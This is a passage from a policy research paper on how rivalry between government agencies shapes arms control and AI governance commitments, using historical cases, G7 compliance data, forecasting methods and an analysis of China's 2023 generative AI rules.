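In *Lost in Transmission*, Casler and Jost (2025) examined India's negotiations with China in 1962 and with Pakistan in 1965, using sources from six countries. They found that a government's own institutions can garble its message before it reaches the other side. An AI incident hotline could fail this way even if every agency wanted it to work. Schub found that advisers' posts affect what they tell leaders during crises. Some concentrate on an adversary's politics, which are hard to assess, and others on its military strength, which is easier to assess. This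 supports a modest version of "where you stand depends on where you sit," in which officials' jobs shape what they know and how sure they are, but not always what they want.

### Three arms control decisions

The evidence on arms control comes mostly from histories of single negotiations. In the three cases below, agencies disagreed and the outcome is now clear. The predictions were reconstructed afterward, so they deserve less trust than forecasts recorded at the time.

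#### The Reagan administration and missiles in Europe

In 1979 NATO decided to put 572 new American missiles in Western Europe, starting in 1983, unless talks with the Soviet Union made them unnecessary. When the Reagan administration prepared its opening offer in 1981, the State Department wanted room to settle for low, equal numbers on both sides. The Defense Department wanted the "zero option," under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its missiles of that kind. Reagan chose the zero option, although many State Department officials doubted that the Soviet Union would ever give up missiles it had already deployed in return for the cancellation of missiles that hadn't arrived yet.

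The next summer the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, worked out a compromise with his Soviet counterpart during a walk in the Jura mountains. Each side would have 75 missile launchers in Europe, and the United States would give up the Pershing II, its fastest new missile. The Pentagon's civilian leaders objected and Reagan refused the deal. In November 1983, as the American missiles arrived, the Soviet delegation walked out. *Deadly Gambits*, a 1984 book by the journalist Strobe Talbott, described the feud in detail and made it look like a major cause of the stalemate.

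But Moscow had rejected Nitze's compromise too, so a united administration would probably also have failed. The stalemate ended in December 1987, when Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty banning all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991.

A unitary-actor analyst in 1981 would have expected the United States to hold out until its deployments gave Moscow a reason to bargain, and then to reach a deal. That is fairly close to what happened, although Gorbachev's rise, which neither theory predicted, also mattered a great deal. An analyst of agency rivalry would have expected the Pentagon to block an agreement, a prediction that would have held for six years before failing. The agency account did better on the treaty's content, because the treaty's central term was the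 one the Pentagon had proposed and the State Department had thought unrealistic.

The same two departments also fought over the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted the testing of missile defences. In October 1985 the White House announced a looser reading of the treaty that would allow tests of new space-based systems, as Pentagon officials had wanted. Secretary of State George Shultz objected, and within about a week the administration compromised by maintaining that the looser reading was correct but agreeing to run the programme under the stricter one. Congress later used its control of the budget to enforce the stricter reading. Here rivalry helped to protect a commitment, because the department that valued the treaty had access to the president and allies in Congress.

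#### China and the nuclear test ban

By 1996 China had carried out 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States. Chinese weapons designers therefore had less data than American ones, and a complete ban would have hindered them more. The Chinese military and nuclear establishment wanted to go on testing, while the foreign ministry worried about the damage to China's reputation if it held out alone among the five recognised nuclear powers. Most of what outsiders know about this disagreement emerged later, so it would have been hard to use in a forecast at the time.

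China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on September 24, 1996, the first day it could. A simple unitary-actor model, in which states protect their relative power, would have predicted a refusal, and so would a veto-player model that gave the military a veto. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston has argued that concern for China's image explains the decision better than military advantage does.

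However, a more careful unitary-actor model fits the case fairly well. It would have predicted that China would sign only after finishing the tests it needed most, and China held its last announced test on July 29, eight weeks before signing. The treaty also restrained other countries, including India. It could not enter into force until 44 named states ratified it, so China's leaders could sign knowing that the full inspection system might be years away.

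The treaty's details show more signs of bargaining within China. China spent much of the negotiation asking for an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, an idea with support among its nuclear scientists, and dropped the demand in June 1996 in return for a possible review later. It also pushed for a higher bar for on-site inspections, although a unified state with secrets to protect would want that too. The final text requires 30 members of a 51-member council to approve an inspection.

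China has never ratified the treaty. It has announced no further tests, though American compliance reports have raised doubts about activity at its test site. A reluctant military could explain why China hasn't ratified, but so could the US Senate's rejection of the treaty in 1999, which left Beijing little reason to go first. The unitary-actor model better explains when China signed, but neither account has a clear advantage in explaining what happened afterwards.

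#### The United States and landmines

At the United Nations in 1994, President Bill Clinton called for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel landmines. Three years later, a group of governments led by Canada was ready to ban them outright. Many of Clinton's diplomats wanted a treaty the United States could sign. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, said American and South Korean troops needed the mines for protection against a North Korean invasion. They also wanted to keep anti-tank systems that came packaged with anti-personnel mines.

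At the final negotiations on the Mine Ban Treaty, in Oslo in September 1997, the American delegation asked for a nine-year delay and an exemption for its mixed systems of anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. The other governments refused, and Clinton announced that the United States would not sign the treaty, which 122 states signed that December.

A unitary-actor model would have predicted this refusal, because the United States had commitments in Korea that Canada and most of the European signatories didn't have, and Russia and China were staying out. An agency model would have predicted it too, because the most reluctant player objected and would have had to carry out the ban. The agency model is more useful on the details, since it identifies the two exemptions that American negotiators couldn't drop and accounts for the gap between what Clinton asked for in 1994 and what he accepted in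 1997. The national interest was also less clear than the chiefs suggested, since 15 retired senior officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, the commander in the 1991 Gulf War, had publicly supported a ban the year before.

Clinton could have overruled the chiefs and decided not to, as Krasner would point out. But he had already had a bruising fight with them in 1993 over gay people serving in the military, and in deciding he presumably considered the damage another one would do.

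Clinton then promised in 1998 that the United States would join by 2006 if the Pentagon found suitable alternatives to its mines. This made the agency that least wanted the ban responsible for meeting the main condition for joining it. The Pentagon hadn't found suitable alternatives by 2004, when President George W. Bush abandoned the goal. A change of president is enough to explain that decision, so the episode is consistent with the agency-rivalry explanation but doesn't prove it. American forces have nevertheless used almost no anti-personnel mines since 1991. A state can follow much of a rule without committing to it, and a forecast of signatures alone would miss that.

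Agencies disagreed in all three countries, but the results were a treaty that lasted three decades, a signature without ratification and a refusal. Knowing about the disagreement alone would not have helped anyone predict which outcome would follow. As in the inspection example, it would have been more useful to know what the most reluctant agency would accept and the consequences of overruling it.

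### How often governments keep summit promises

Measuring how often governments keep their word takes many cases. The University of Toronto's G7 Research Group has scored the promises of the G7, a club of seven rich democracies plus the European Union, every year since 1996. The group chooses a few of the promises made at each summit and checks what each member has done about them by the next summit.

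Under the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), a member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for work in progress and −1 for failure. To turn an average into a percentage, the group adds 1, divides by 2 and multiplies by 100. A member that kept each promise only partly would therefore score 50 percent.

The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) has the latest results. They cover 20 of the 148 promises that leaders made in Canada in June 2025, and actions up to June 1, 2026.

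| Member | Fully kept | Partly kept | Not kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18 | 2 | 0 | 95% |
| Canada | 17 | 3 | 0 | 93% |
| United Kingdom | 16 | 4 | 0 | 90% |
| Germany | 13 | 5 | 2 | 78% |
| Italy | 12 | 7 | 1 | 78% |
| France | 11 | 7 | 2 | 73% |
| United States | 12 | 5 | 3 | 73% |
| Japan | 7 | 12 | 1 | 65% |
| **All members** | **106** | **45** | **9** | **80%** |

Members fully kept 106 of 160 promises, or about two in three, so the average score of 80 percent is not the share of promises they fully kept. That average was lower than for any of the previous four summits, which scored between 90 and 96 percent.

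#### What the scores leave out

For this question, a weakness of the scoring method is that it does not distinguish ordinary delay from Putnam's involuntary defection, the kind of failure that depends on domestic politics, as when a parliament blocks a promise that the government sincerely meant to keep. The manual gives the middle score, 0, both to work still under way and to cases where something outside the executive, such as a legislature, gets in the way.

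The group usually stops checking after about a year, long before many promises lapse. It also doesn't require evidence that the summit caused a member's action, so a government that does what it promised by coincidence can still get full marks, which pushes scores up. But under the manual, analysts give a −1 when they can't find any evidence, which penalises governments that act in secret. That would be a serious problem for promises about military or classified AI. Analysts may also prefer promises that members can fulfil within a year and that leave a public record, so the 20 they check may not resemble the other 128.

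#### What goes with a kept promise

Rapson and Kirton (2024), in *AI for Global Governance*, looked for patterns in 5,994 of these G7 assessments and 7,940 similar ones for the larger G20. Members had fully met 62 percent of the G7 promises and 54 percent of the G20 ones.

Two of their results concern agencies. G7 members were more likely to keep a promise if the responsible ministers had met before the summit or if the G7 had set up a body of officials on the subject. The estimated effects were 30 percent and 22 percent, respectively. Both arrangements involve the people who will have to do the work early in the process. But governments also hold more meetings about subjects they already care about, so the meetings may result from commitment rather than cause it.

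In G20 commitments, mentioning a date was associated with 40 percent less compliance, and mentioning a sum of money with 55 percent less. Vague promises are hard to break, so comparing a vague pledge's high compliance score with a detailed pledge's low score is risky.

All the measured characteristics together explained only 7.3 percent of the variation in G7 compliance and 8.3 percent for the G20. A standard regression predicted 67 percent of new cases correctly, but for the G7 that is only slightly better than always guessing "fully met", which would have been right about 62 percent of the time. A more flexible machine-learning model reached 88 percent for the G7 and 86 percent for the G20, though these high scores could partly reflect overlap between cases. If the training data included Canada's and Italy's results on a promise, predicting France's result on the same promise would be easier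 than forecasting a new one. Neither model measured conflict between agencies, so their accuracy can't show whether rivalry helps predict compliance.

#### The promises about AI

G7 members appear to have an excellent record of keeping their AI commitments. In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) reports average compliance of 92 percent, compared with 78 percent for all subjects, and concludes that what leaders promise at summits "their governments then do back home."

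That average comes from four of the 57 promises that G7 leaders made about AI between 2018 and 2024. The four were to promote job retraining (75 percent), to keep exploring ways to share research (100 percent), to rally partners around a "human centric" approach before a conference in Paris (94 percent), and to have ministers set up the Hiroshima AI process, a series of talks on generative AI (100 percent). None of them required a government to test a model or restrain its army. Only the Hiroshima promise comes close to an AI safety commitment, and members could keep it by starting a discussion.

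More recent scores don't fill the gap, because they cover things that economic ministries generally want to do anyway. The G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) assessed a promise about AI at work. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen assessed one about helping small businesses adopt AI and another about using AI in energy supply chains, and members scored 88 percent on each. The summits have also moved away from safety. Kirton counts 21 of the 24 AI promises in 2018 as dealing with risks, but only 8 of the 47 in the leaders' 2025 statement on AI.

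### What to expect for AI

A reasonable starting estimate is that G7 governments will fully keep about two-thirds of their easy AI promises, such as holding talks or publishing guidance, within a year, and will partly keep most of the others. The estimate should be lower for promises to test frontier models by a given date or to pay for inspectors, but how much lower is a matter of judgement because the G7 group hasn't scored promises like these. The estimate is an even rougher guide to China, which isn't in the G7.

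A forecaster shouldn't change that estimate much on news of a quarrel between two agencies. The estimate should fall more if the agency that has to do the work opposed the promise, can't easily be replaced, and answers to a leader who is now focused on other issues. Clinton's 2006 landmine target met all three conditions. The estimate should be higher if the promise suits the agency in charge, even if other agencies dislike it.

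Rivalry is more useful for predicting what a commitment will contain. Observers could tell from the Joint Chiefs' objections which exemptions the United States would demand in Oslo, and the Pentagon's zero option became the core of the 1987 treaty. In AI negotiations, the equivalent clues are the exceptions a defence ministry or intelligence agency requests in advance, such as excluding classified systems from a testing rule. If the leader hasn't publicly rejected such an exception, it will probably survive in some form.

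Some AI commitments will also be harder to check than the missile treaty was. Inspectors could count missiles and watch workers cut them up, but they would have nothing comparable to count when checking a promise to keep humans in charge of military AI.

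## How can rivalry be measured in advance and turned into a forecast?

Agencies rarely publish their objections to a policy, so a forecaster has to infer rivalry from indirect evidence. Jiang's *How China's State Council Coordinates Policy* does this for 26 groups that the State Council, China's cabinet, set up between 2004 and 2015 to get ministries to work together.

For each group, Jiang took the policies that ministries had issued on their own in the same field over the previous five years and calculated a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to study monopolies. The index is the sum of the squares of each ministry's percentage share of the policies. It is 10,000 (100²) if one ministry issued every policy, and 2,500 (4 × 25²) if four ministries issued a quarter each. A low number means that several ministries are competing over the same field.

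Ministries generally issued more joint policies after a group was formed. Among groups without a top leader, the increase was smaller in crowded fields. Within crowded fields, the increase was larger when a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body, led the group. Only four groups had such a leader, so the evidence for that difference is weak. The index also measures crowding rather than conflict, and ministries can share a field peacefully. But all of Jiang's data on crowding came from before the groups existed, as a forecast requires.

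### Six signs of rivalry

The signatures on a rule show which bodies have accepted responsibility for it. In China they also show the rule's rank, because the premier signs State Council regulations and ministers sign departmental rules. However, published copies often omit the signatures, according to the Library of Congress (2014).

A long list of signatories can reflect cooperation rather than hard bargaining. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found that the Cyberspace Administration drafted the early AI regulations itself and added other ministries at the end, to win their support and help with enforcement. Nine bodies signed its 2021 guidance on algorithms and only three signed its 2022 rules on synthetic media, but it is unclear from the counts whether the other six had lost an argument or had nothing to do with deepfakes. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023)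 used joint signatures to measure cooperation in a study of 8,318 Chinese science policies, 1,799 of which had several signatories. The order of the names, as on China's 2023 rules for generative AI, may only reflect the ministries' official ranking.

Who leads a delegation or task force is a clue to whose priorities the head of government favours. In October 2026 Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio and a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). A forecaster might therefore reasonably expect more attention to secrecy and foreign threats. But a president may also pick someone out of personal trust, whatever agency that person runs.

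Overlapping legal mandates show where agencies could fight. *Commission Versus Council Secretariat*, a study of EU foreign policy, found that the two bodies generally cooperated, with tensions in a few cases where their roles were unclear. Overlap can also be useful. Government Executive's *When Interagency Conflict Is a Good Thing* (2018) describes research by Farber and O'Connell, who argue that some kinds of conflict between agencies prevent groupthink. A shared mandate is better evidence of rivalry if both agencies have tried to use it, for example by issuing competing rules.

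Budgets and vacancies are harder to fake than statements. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* reports that Susie Wiles, then White House chief of staff, spent eight months coordinating the many departments working on AI, and that staff upheavals later left a gap. Disputes can drag on without a coordinator. But a post can also stay empty because hiring is slow, and an agency can be short of money because the legislature is cutting every budget, so neither necessarily indicates rivalry.

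Conflicting public statements can come from one leader who wants two things. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the order on testing frontier models before release, which *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described as a sharp change of policy. Six days later, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a directive calling for closer partnerships with AI companies. If the Commerce Department had announced the first and the Pentagon the second, they would have looked like a feud between the two agencies. Statements are better evidence of rivalry when two agencies disagree about the same decision and the leader hasn't yet taken a side.

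Leaks can reveal things that organisation charts don't show. The news about the Commerce centre's staff reporting to the White House came from unnamed sources, according to the headline of PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). But people often leak to change a decision they dislike, so leaks tend to overrepresent the losing side.

How much of this evidence a forecaster can get depends on the capital.

| Sign | Beijing | Washington | Brussels |
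|---|---|---|---|
| **Signatures** | Public for most final rules, but not the talks behind them | Public, though agencies' comments on draft orders usually aren't | Public, often with a list of the departments consulted |
| **Who leads** | Public for major meetings, through state media | Public, but changes often | Public |
| **Legal mandates** | Partly public, in general terms | Mostly public, apart from classified directives | Public |
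| **Budgets and vacancies** | Little detail | Good for civilian agencies, poor for intelligence | Good for EU bodies, uneven for national regulators |
| **Conflicting statements** | Rare | Common | Common among governments, rarer within the Commission |
| **Leaks** | Very rare | Common | Common, especially of draft laws |

### Have signs like these predicted anything?

In *The Logic of Statute Ambiguity*, Jiang (2023) tested a cruder sign of rivalry by counting the ministries and provinces that helped draft or commented on each of 167 Chinese laws passed between 1993 and 2021. Laws with more participants were vaguer about who would enforce them and what the penalties would be. Laws that drew more agency comments per article were also vaguer. So were laws on the party leadership's agenda, possibly because pressure to pass a law quickly encourages vague compromises.

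Jiang then looked at 62 sets of regulations that the State Council had issued to implement laws. A year after the relevant law took effect, 47 percent of them had not appeared. The regulations took longer when the law was unclear about who would enforce it, but vagueness about penalties made no significant difference.

Comparing a draft law with its final text can show in advance that a dispute between agencies isn't over. The commerce ministry, the NDRC and the agency that regulated businesses all wanted to enforce China's Anti-Monopoly Law of 2007. A 2004 draft favoured the commerce ministry, but the final law left the choice to the State Council. The three agencies ended up dividing the work, and the State Council didn't finish setting out their duties until after the law had taken effect.

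*Why Defend Something I Don't Agree with* (Laloux and Panning, 2021) measured how much the European Parliament and the Council changed the Commission's proposals for 216 EU laws. It used two signs of conflict within the Commission: whether the commissioners had to discuss a proposal at a meeting instead of approving it in writing, and how many departments were involved. Both were associated with more changes. But once the study accounted for how far the Parliament's and the Council's opening positions were from the proposal, only the number of departments was still associated with more changes. Each extra department was associated with only about 1 percent more.

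Neither study observed conflict directly, and a complicated law may involve more agencies and take longer even if they get along. Still, Jiang's finding about enforcement suggests that a forecaster should check whether a commitment specifies who must carry it out.

### How the evidence can mislead

To avoid blaming every failed commitment on rivalry, researchers should define rivalry beforehand, use only documents dated before the outcome, and have people who don't know the outcome classify them. It also helps to have several people classify the documents separately, as Jiang's assistants did with the laws, and then compare their answers.

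It is also a mistake to study only disputed commitments, because undisputed ones may fail just as often, as the earlier example of 20 commitments showed. Jiang's 62 regulations have the opposite problem, because they include only regulations that the State Council eventually issued. Any regulation that ministries blocked would be missing from the data, so the true rate of delay and failure is probably higher than 47 percent.

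Secrecy makes some governments look more united than they are. Jiang concluded that the early stages of Chinese lawmaking are often too opaque for outsiders to tell where each agency stands. Suppose agencies in Washington and Beijing each have ten serious disputes over AI in a year, and outsiders learn of eight in Washington and one in Beijing. A simple count would show eight times as many disputes in Washington. Comparing a government with its own past is safer, but this also fails if the government becomes more secretive.

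The problem extends beyond China. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that many details of the American process for handling advanced models were confidential in August 2026. European commissioners usually present their decisions as unanimous. Hartlapp, Metz and Rauh (2015), in *Conflict inside the European Commission is a key factor*, reconstructed how the Commission drafted 48 laws between 1999 and 2009, mainly from 150 interviews with officials. They found that departments nevertheless had substantially different positions in more than three-quarters of the cases.

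Some leaders create rivalry on purpose. Franklin Roosevelt often gave subordinates overlapping jobs, partly so that big decisions would come back to him. In 1943, when two wartime economic agencies were fighting in public, Roosevelt took the work away from both agency heads without deciding who was right, and called for new people "unencumbered by interagency dissension and bitterness." Tevi Troy's book *Fight House* describes Trump as encouraging and enjoying conflict among staff, according to The Algemeiner's *Looking at Rivalries in the White House, From Truman to Trump* (2020). Under such a leader, open rivalry may be a sign that the leader is in control and may be able to end it quickly.

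An outside event can also affect both the agencies and the outcome. Hartlapp and colleagues found that when the public cared more about an issue, Commission departments were driven more by ideology and the wish to expand their powers. NPC Observer's *Scholarship Highlight Haste and Delay in the Chinese Legislative System* (2018) includes an abstract in which the political scientist Rory Truex links the fate of Chinese laws to divisions among leaders and sudden surges of public attention. After a frightening AI accident, then, agencies might fight harder for control while the government passes a law faster. A researcher who ignored the accident could wrongly conclude that rivalry speeds up lawmaking.

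### A worked forecast

The following numbers are invented to show the method. Suppose 40 percent of the communication channels leaders announce are working within a year. Suppose also that the government names and staffs a lead agency within three months of the announcement in 70 percent of the cases that later succeed and 30 percent of those that fail.

Out of 100 channels, 40 will work, and 28 of those will have had a staffed lead agency early on. The other 60 will fail, and 18 of those will have had one. So of the 46 channels with a staffed lead agency, 28 (61 percent) will work. Of the 54 without one, 12 (22 percent) will work. A forecaster should therefore move from 40 percent up to 61 percent after seeing a staffed lead agency, or down to 22 percent if three months pass without one. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

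The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, can be used to check whether such updates help. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecast gives a channel a 61 percent chance of working and the channel works, the score is (1 − 0.61)², or about 0.15.

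| Forecast | Score if the channel works | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **40%**, the baseline | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| **61%**, with a staffed lead agency | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| **22%**, without one | 0.61 | 0.05 |

The updated forecast does worse than the baseline when a staffed channel fails or an unstaffed one works, which happens in 30 of the 100 cases. Its average score over all 100 is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the baseline. That improvement is useful but modest, and it would be hard to detect with few cases. Over ten channels, the baseline would have roughly a one-in-four chance of scoring better by luck. The expected advantage would reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance, at about 90 channels. There are far fewer comparable AI agreements, so for now their scores can't show which theory is better.

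A forecast also needs a baseline. For a Chinese AI law, one could start with Truex's finding that 48 percent of laws are not passed within the period set in legislative plans, and about 12 percent take more than ten years. No comparable record exists for AI incident channels between rival powers, so any starting figure for those is a guess.

A sign is more useful for forecasting the more its frequency differs between successes and failures. Disagreement among agencies may be too common to help. Suppose it occurs in 80 percent of failures and 75 percent of successes. Learning of a disagreement would then lower the forecast probability of success only from 40 to 38 percent.

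Forecasters can also err by counting the same evidence twice. If they treated the agency's staff and budget as independent signs, each with the 70 and 30 percent pattern, the forecast would rise to 78 percent. But an agency with staff almost always has a budget, so the budget adds little evidence and the forecast should stay near 61 percent.

An accurate forecast of this kind wouldn't prove that rivalry matters, because a unified state that wanted a channel would also staff it. Allison's organisational model likewise predicts that governments will do what they have the staff to do. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to look at how the decision was made.

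### Finding the cause afterwards

Process tracing tests explanations for a single event by looking for evidence that should exist if each one is true. Hoop tests and smoking-gun tests are especially useful here. An explanation has to pass a hoop test to stay in contention, but passing doesn't prove it. A smoking gun is evidence that strongly supports an explanation, although the explanation can be true without it.

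The American order of June 2026 made testing before release voluntary. An agency worried about slowing down companies may have blocked a compulsory version, or Trump may never have wanted one.

A hoop test for the first explanation is whether the agency saw the draft before the text was final, because otherwise it can't have blocked anything. A smoking gun would be a dated draft with compulsory testing, followed by a written objection from the agency and then a new draft that adopted the agency's wording.

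The next table puts illustrative numbers on both tests for a researcher who starts out thinking that the first explanation is 30 percent likely.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the agency blocked a compulsory version | Chance of finding it otherwise | New probability if found | New probability if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hoop test:** the agency saw the draft in time | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
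| **Smoking gun:** drafts and a written objection | 20% | 2% | 81% | 26% |

The explanation fails the hoop test only if there is good evidence that the agency didn't see the draft, and failing nearly rules the explanation out. If the researcher can't find out whether the agency saw the draft, as will often happen in Beijing, the probability should stay close to 30 percent. Failing to find the smoking gun also changes the probability little, because governments keep most such documents secret.

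### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each AI commitment, whether it is a Chinese rule on chatbots or an American pledge about weapons:

1. **What did each theory predict?** The prediction should cover both the text of the commitment and whether the government would keep it.
2. **What happened?** Making the commitment and keeping it count as separate results.
3. **Which rival cause fits?** The main candidates are the national interest, the leader's wishes, pressure from companies, an outside shock and a simple lack of capacity.
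4. **What evidence would separate them?** It could be a draft, a budget line, a change in the agency responsible or a leader's reaction to delay, and it counts only if the competing explanations predict different things about it.

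## Did rivalry between China's internet regulator and its economic planners weaken its AI rules?

On April 11, 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text and images. ChatGPT was less than five months old, and Baidu, the Chinese search company, had opened its own chatbot to invited users only a month earlier. The draft would have required companies to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, call that standard effectively impossible. Language models learn from huge numbers of web pages, including novels, rumours and mistakes, so almost any company with a chatbot would have immediately broken the rule.

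Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles suggesting specific changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly for similar ones. On July 13 the government published a much softer text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15. Seven bodies signed it, with the CAC first and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, second.

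The NDRC hadn't signed the CAC's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so the planners may have had a say for the first time and may have pulled the later rules towards growth.

### What changed between April and July

The legal scholar Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the two texts.

| Provision | April draft | July text |
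|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate and objective | Providers must take appropriate steps towards those goals |
| **Illegal output** | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent it | No three-month deadline |
| **Users who break the rules** | Providers must suspend or end the service, even for breaches of social or commercial ethics | Providers may warn users or limit functions, and only illegal conduct counts |
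| **Research and in-house tools** | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the public in China can't use them |

The change to the training-data rule mattered most. The draft put a company at fault if its data contained falsehoods, but the final text does so only if the company didn't try hard enough to keep them out, which is close to an ordinary negligence standard.

The CAC kept the requirements closest to its main job. Providers still have to uphold "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and be listed in the CAC's algorithm registry before it launches. Zhang considers this a licensing requirement, and at the time no other country had one for generative AI.

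A technical committee linked to the CAC then filled in the details, replacing an impossible demand with a pass mark. Under its 2024 requirements, companies had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent had to be free of 31 listed risks, which range from subversion to discrimination.

The CAC has enforced the rules that remained. It registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, and Singer and Sheehan report that its specialist teams checked how models answered politically sensitive questions. Bureaucratic politics predicts this, since the agency in charge put its effort into the part it cared about most. But China's leaders also care about political content, so this enforcement may simply be what they wanted.

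### Were the planners a cause or a tool?

Zhang gives the bureaucratic account, in which the July text appears to be a compromise after hard negotiations between the CAC and other agencies, with the NDRC, the industry ministry and the science ministry acting as counterweights. The text reflects their influence by citing a law on scientific progress that the science ministry oversees. It also encourages companies and institutions to work together on data and computing power, which are concerns of the planners and the industry ministry. The argument applies the idea of fragmented authoritarianism, since the CAC was powerful but did not have sole authority over AI.

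Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders loosen control when they think the country is behind in technology and the economy is weak, and tighten it when they feel strong. In early 2023 the leaders had reason to feel weak. ChatGPT had shown that American companies were ahead, American export controls threatened China's supply of advanced chips, and the economy had grown by only 3.1 percent in 2022. On this view, the party "empowered" the NDRC because it wanted growth, and the planners' signature was a result of the change in policy rather than its cause.

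Both accounts imply a softer text in July, but they differ on what would have happened without the NDRC. The CAC should have stayed strict wherever it acted alone if the planners caused the softening, but should have softened those rules too if the leadership caused it.

#### The signatures prove little

The NDRC's place as second signatory is weaker evidence of its influence than it looks. The six names after the CAC follow the ministries' official ranking, so the NDRC was bound to come second once it agreed to sign. Singer and Sheehan nonetheless treat the order of signatures as a measure of influence.

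Earlier AI rules also had co-signers. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) lists the industry ministry among the signatories of both the 2021 and the 2022 rules. Both date from a period of tight control, so a co-signer with an interest in growth doesn't guarantee a lenient rule.

The NDRC's signature is more informative because it shows that the planners saw the text before it was final. The bureaucratic account therefore passes a hoop test, meaning it meets a condition that must hold if it is true. There is no public smoking-gun evidence, such as a written NDRC objection. Zhang infers the negotiations largely from the differences between the two texts, which are what the negotiations are supposed to explain.

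#### Signs of a decision higher up

Seventeen days after the CAC published its draft, the Politburo, the party's top policymaking body, discussed the economy. The official summary of the meeting called for paying attention to the development of general-purpose AI, creating an environment that encouraged innovation, and guarding against risks. The CAC couldn't easily have ignored this, because it answers to a party commission chaired by Xi Jinping.

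The CAC also loosened rules that the NDRC didn't sign. In August 2023, the State Council asked for easier data transfers in a document on attracting foreign investment. The next month, after complaints from businesses and investors, the CAC proposed to exempt most transfers of business and personal data abroad from its security assessments. It issued the final version alone in March 2024.

The data rules are the best evidence against the idea that the CAC softened its rules only because a rival controlled the drafting. They don't rule out rivalry, because economic ministries could have lobbied for the State Council's document. If so, they succeeded by persuading the leadership rather than by blocking the CAC.

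#### Why was the April draft so strict?

Timing is also a problem for the leadership account. ChatGPT, the chip controls, the bad economic year and the street protests against Covid lockdowns all came before the first draft in April 2023. If the leaders' mood decided what regulators wrote, that draft should already have been mild.

Singer and Sheehan explain that regulators "initially followed their established control-focused playbook." This explanation is sensible, but it relies on Allison's organisational model, in which agencies repeat what they did last time until someone stops them. The draft covered nearly the same ground as the CAC's rules on deepfakes, and a theory based only on the leadership would not have accounted for that repetition.

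There is also little sign that top leaders chose the final wording. Sheehan argues that Xi sets the general direction but doesn't seem to write specific AI rules. Much of the content comes from mid-level officials, scholars, journalists and companies. For example, the internet company Tencent popularised the term "deep synthesis", and regulators adopted it in place of the more alarming "deepfakes". The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms protect delivery workers because a magazine article about their working conditions caused a public outcry in 2020.

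Companies have weakened Chinese laws before. The first published draft of China's e-commerce law had eight detailed provisions on protecting data, and most were gone after intensive lobbying by technology firms. Companies and scholars could therefore be responsible for many of the specific changes in the 2023 measures, especially since scholars had published similar suggestions.

Most likely, the CAC wrote the kind of draft it was used to writing, the leadership signalled that it wanted growth, and the planners, scholars and companies then helped revise the text to match. The NDRC's rise was mostly a means of carrying out the leadership's decision. There is perhaps a one-in-four chance that the July text would have stayed close to the April draft without the NDRC's own pressure.

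The leaders also strengthened the NDRC later. The NDRC reviews whether new policies fit the government's economic goals, and in December 2023 the party's annual economic meeting called for extending this review to policies outside economics. This came too late to explain the July text, but the NDRC may have more independent influence over later rules, because an agency given power to carry out a leader's wishes can keep using it when the leader is busy with something else.

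### Do the theories fit 2017 to 2026?

One case can't settle the question, so the table applies both accounts to the whole period. Its first three rows use the periods and economic figures in Singer and Sheehan. The bureaucratic account's predictions depend on which agency leads.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI, and the economy | Control-and-growth account | Bureaucratic account | What happened |
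|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2017 to early 2020** | Behind; growth of about 6.5% | Light rules | Light rules, because the science ministry leads | Heavy investment, few rules |
| **2020 to late 2022** | Strong; growth of 2.3%, then 8.4% | Tight rules | Tight rules, because the CAC leads | Binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| **Late 2022 to early 2025** | Behind; growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Looser rules | Strict drafts that soften when economic agencies join | Softer rules on generative AI and data exports |
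| **Early 2025 to late 2026** | Strong; weak economy, at least at first | Unclear, because the two factors conflict | Strict where the CAC leads, flexible where the NDRC does | Binding labels, a voluntary safety framework, no general AI law |

Both accounts fit the first three periods because the leading agency and the Politburo's concerns changed at about the same time. Either one alone would have predicted the rules about as well as the other.

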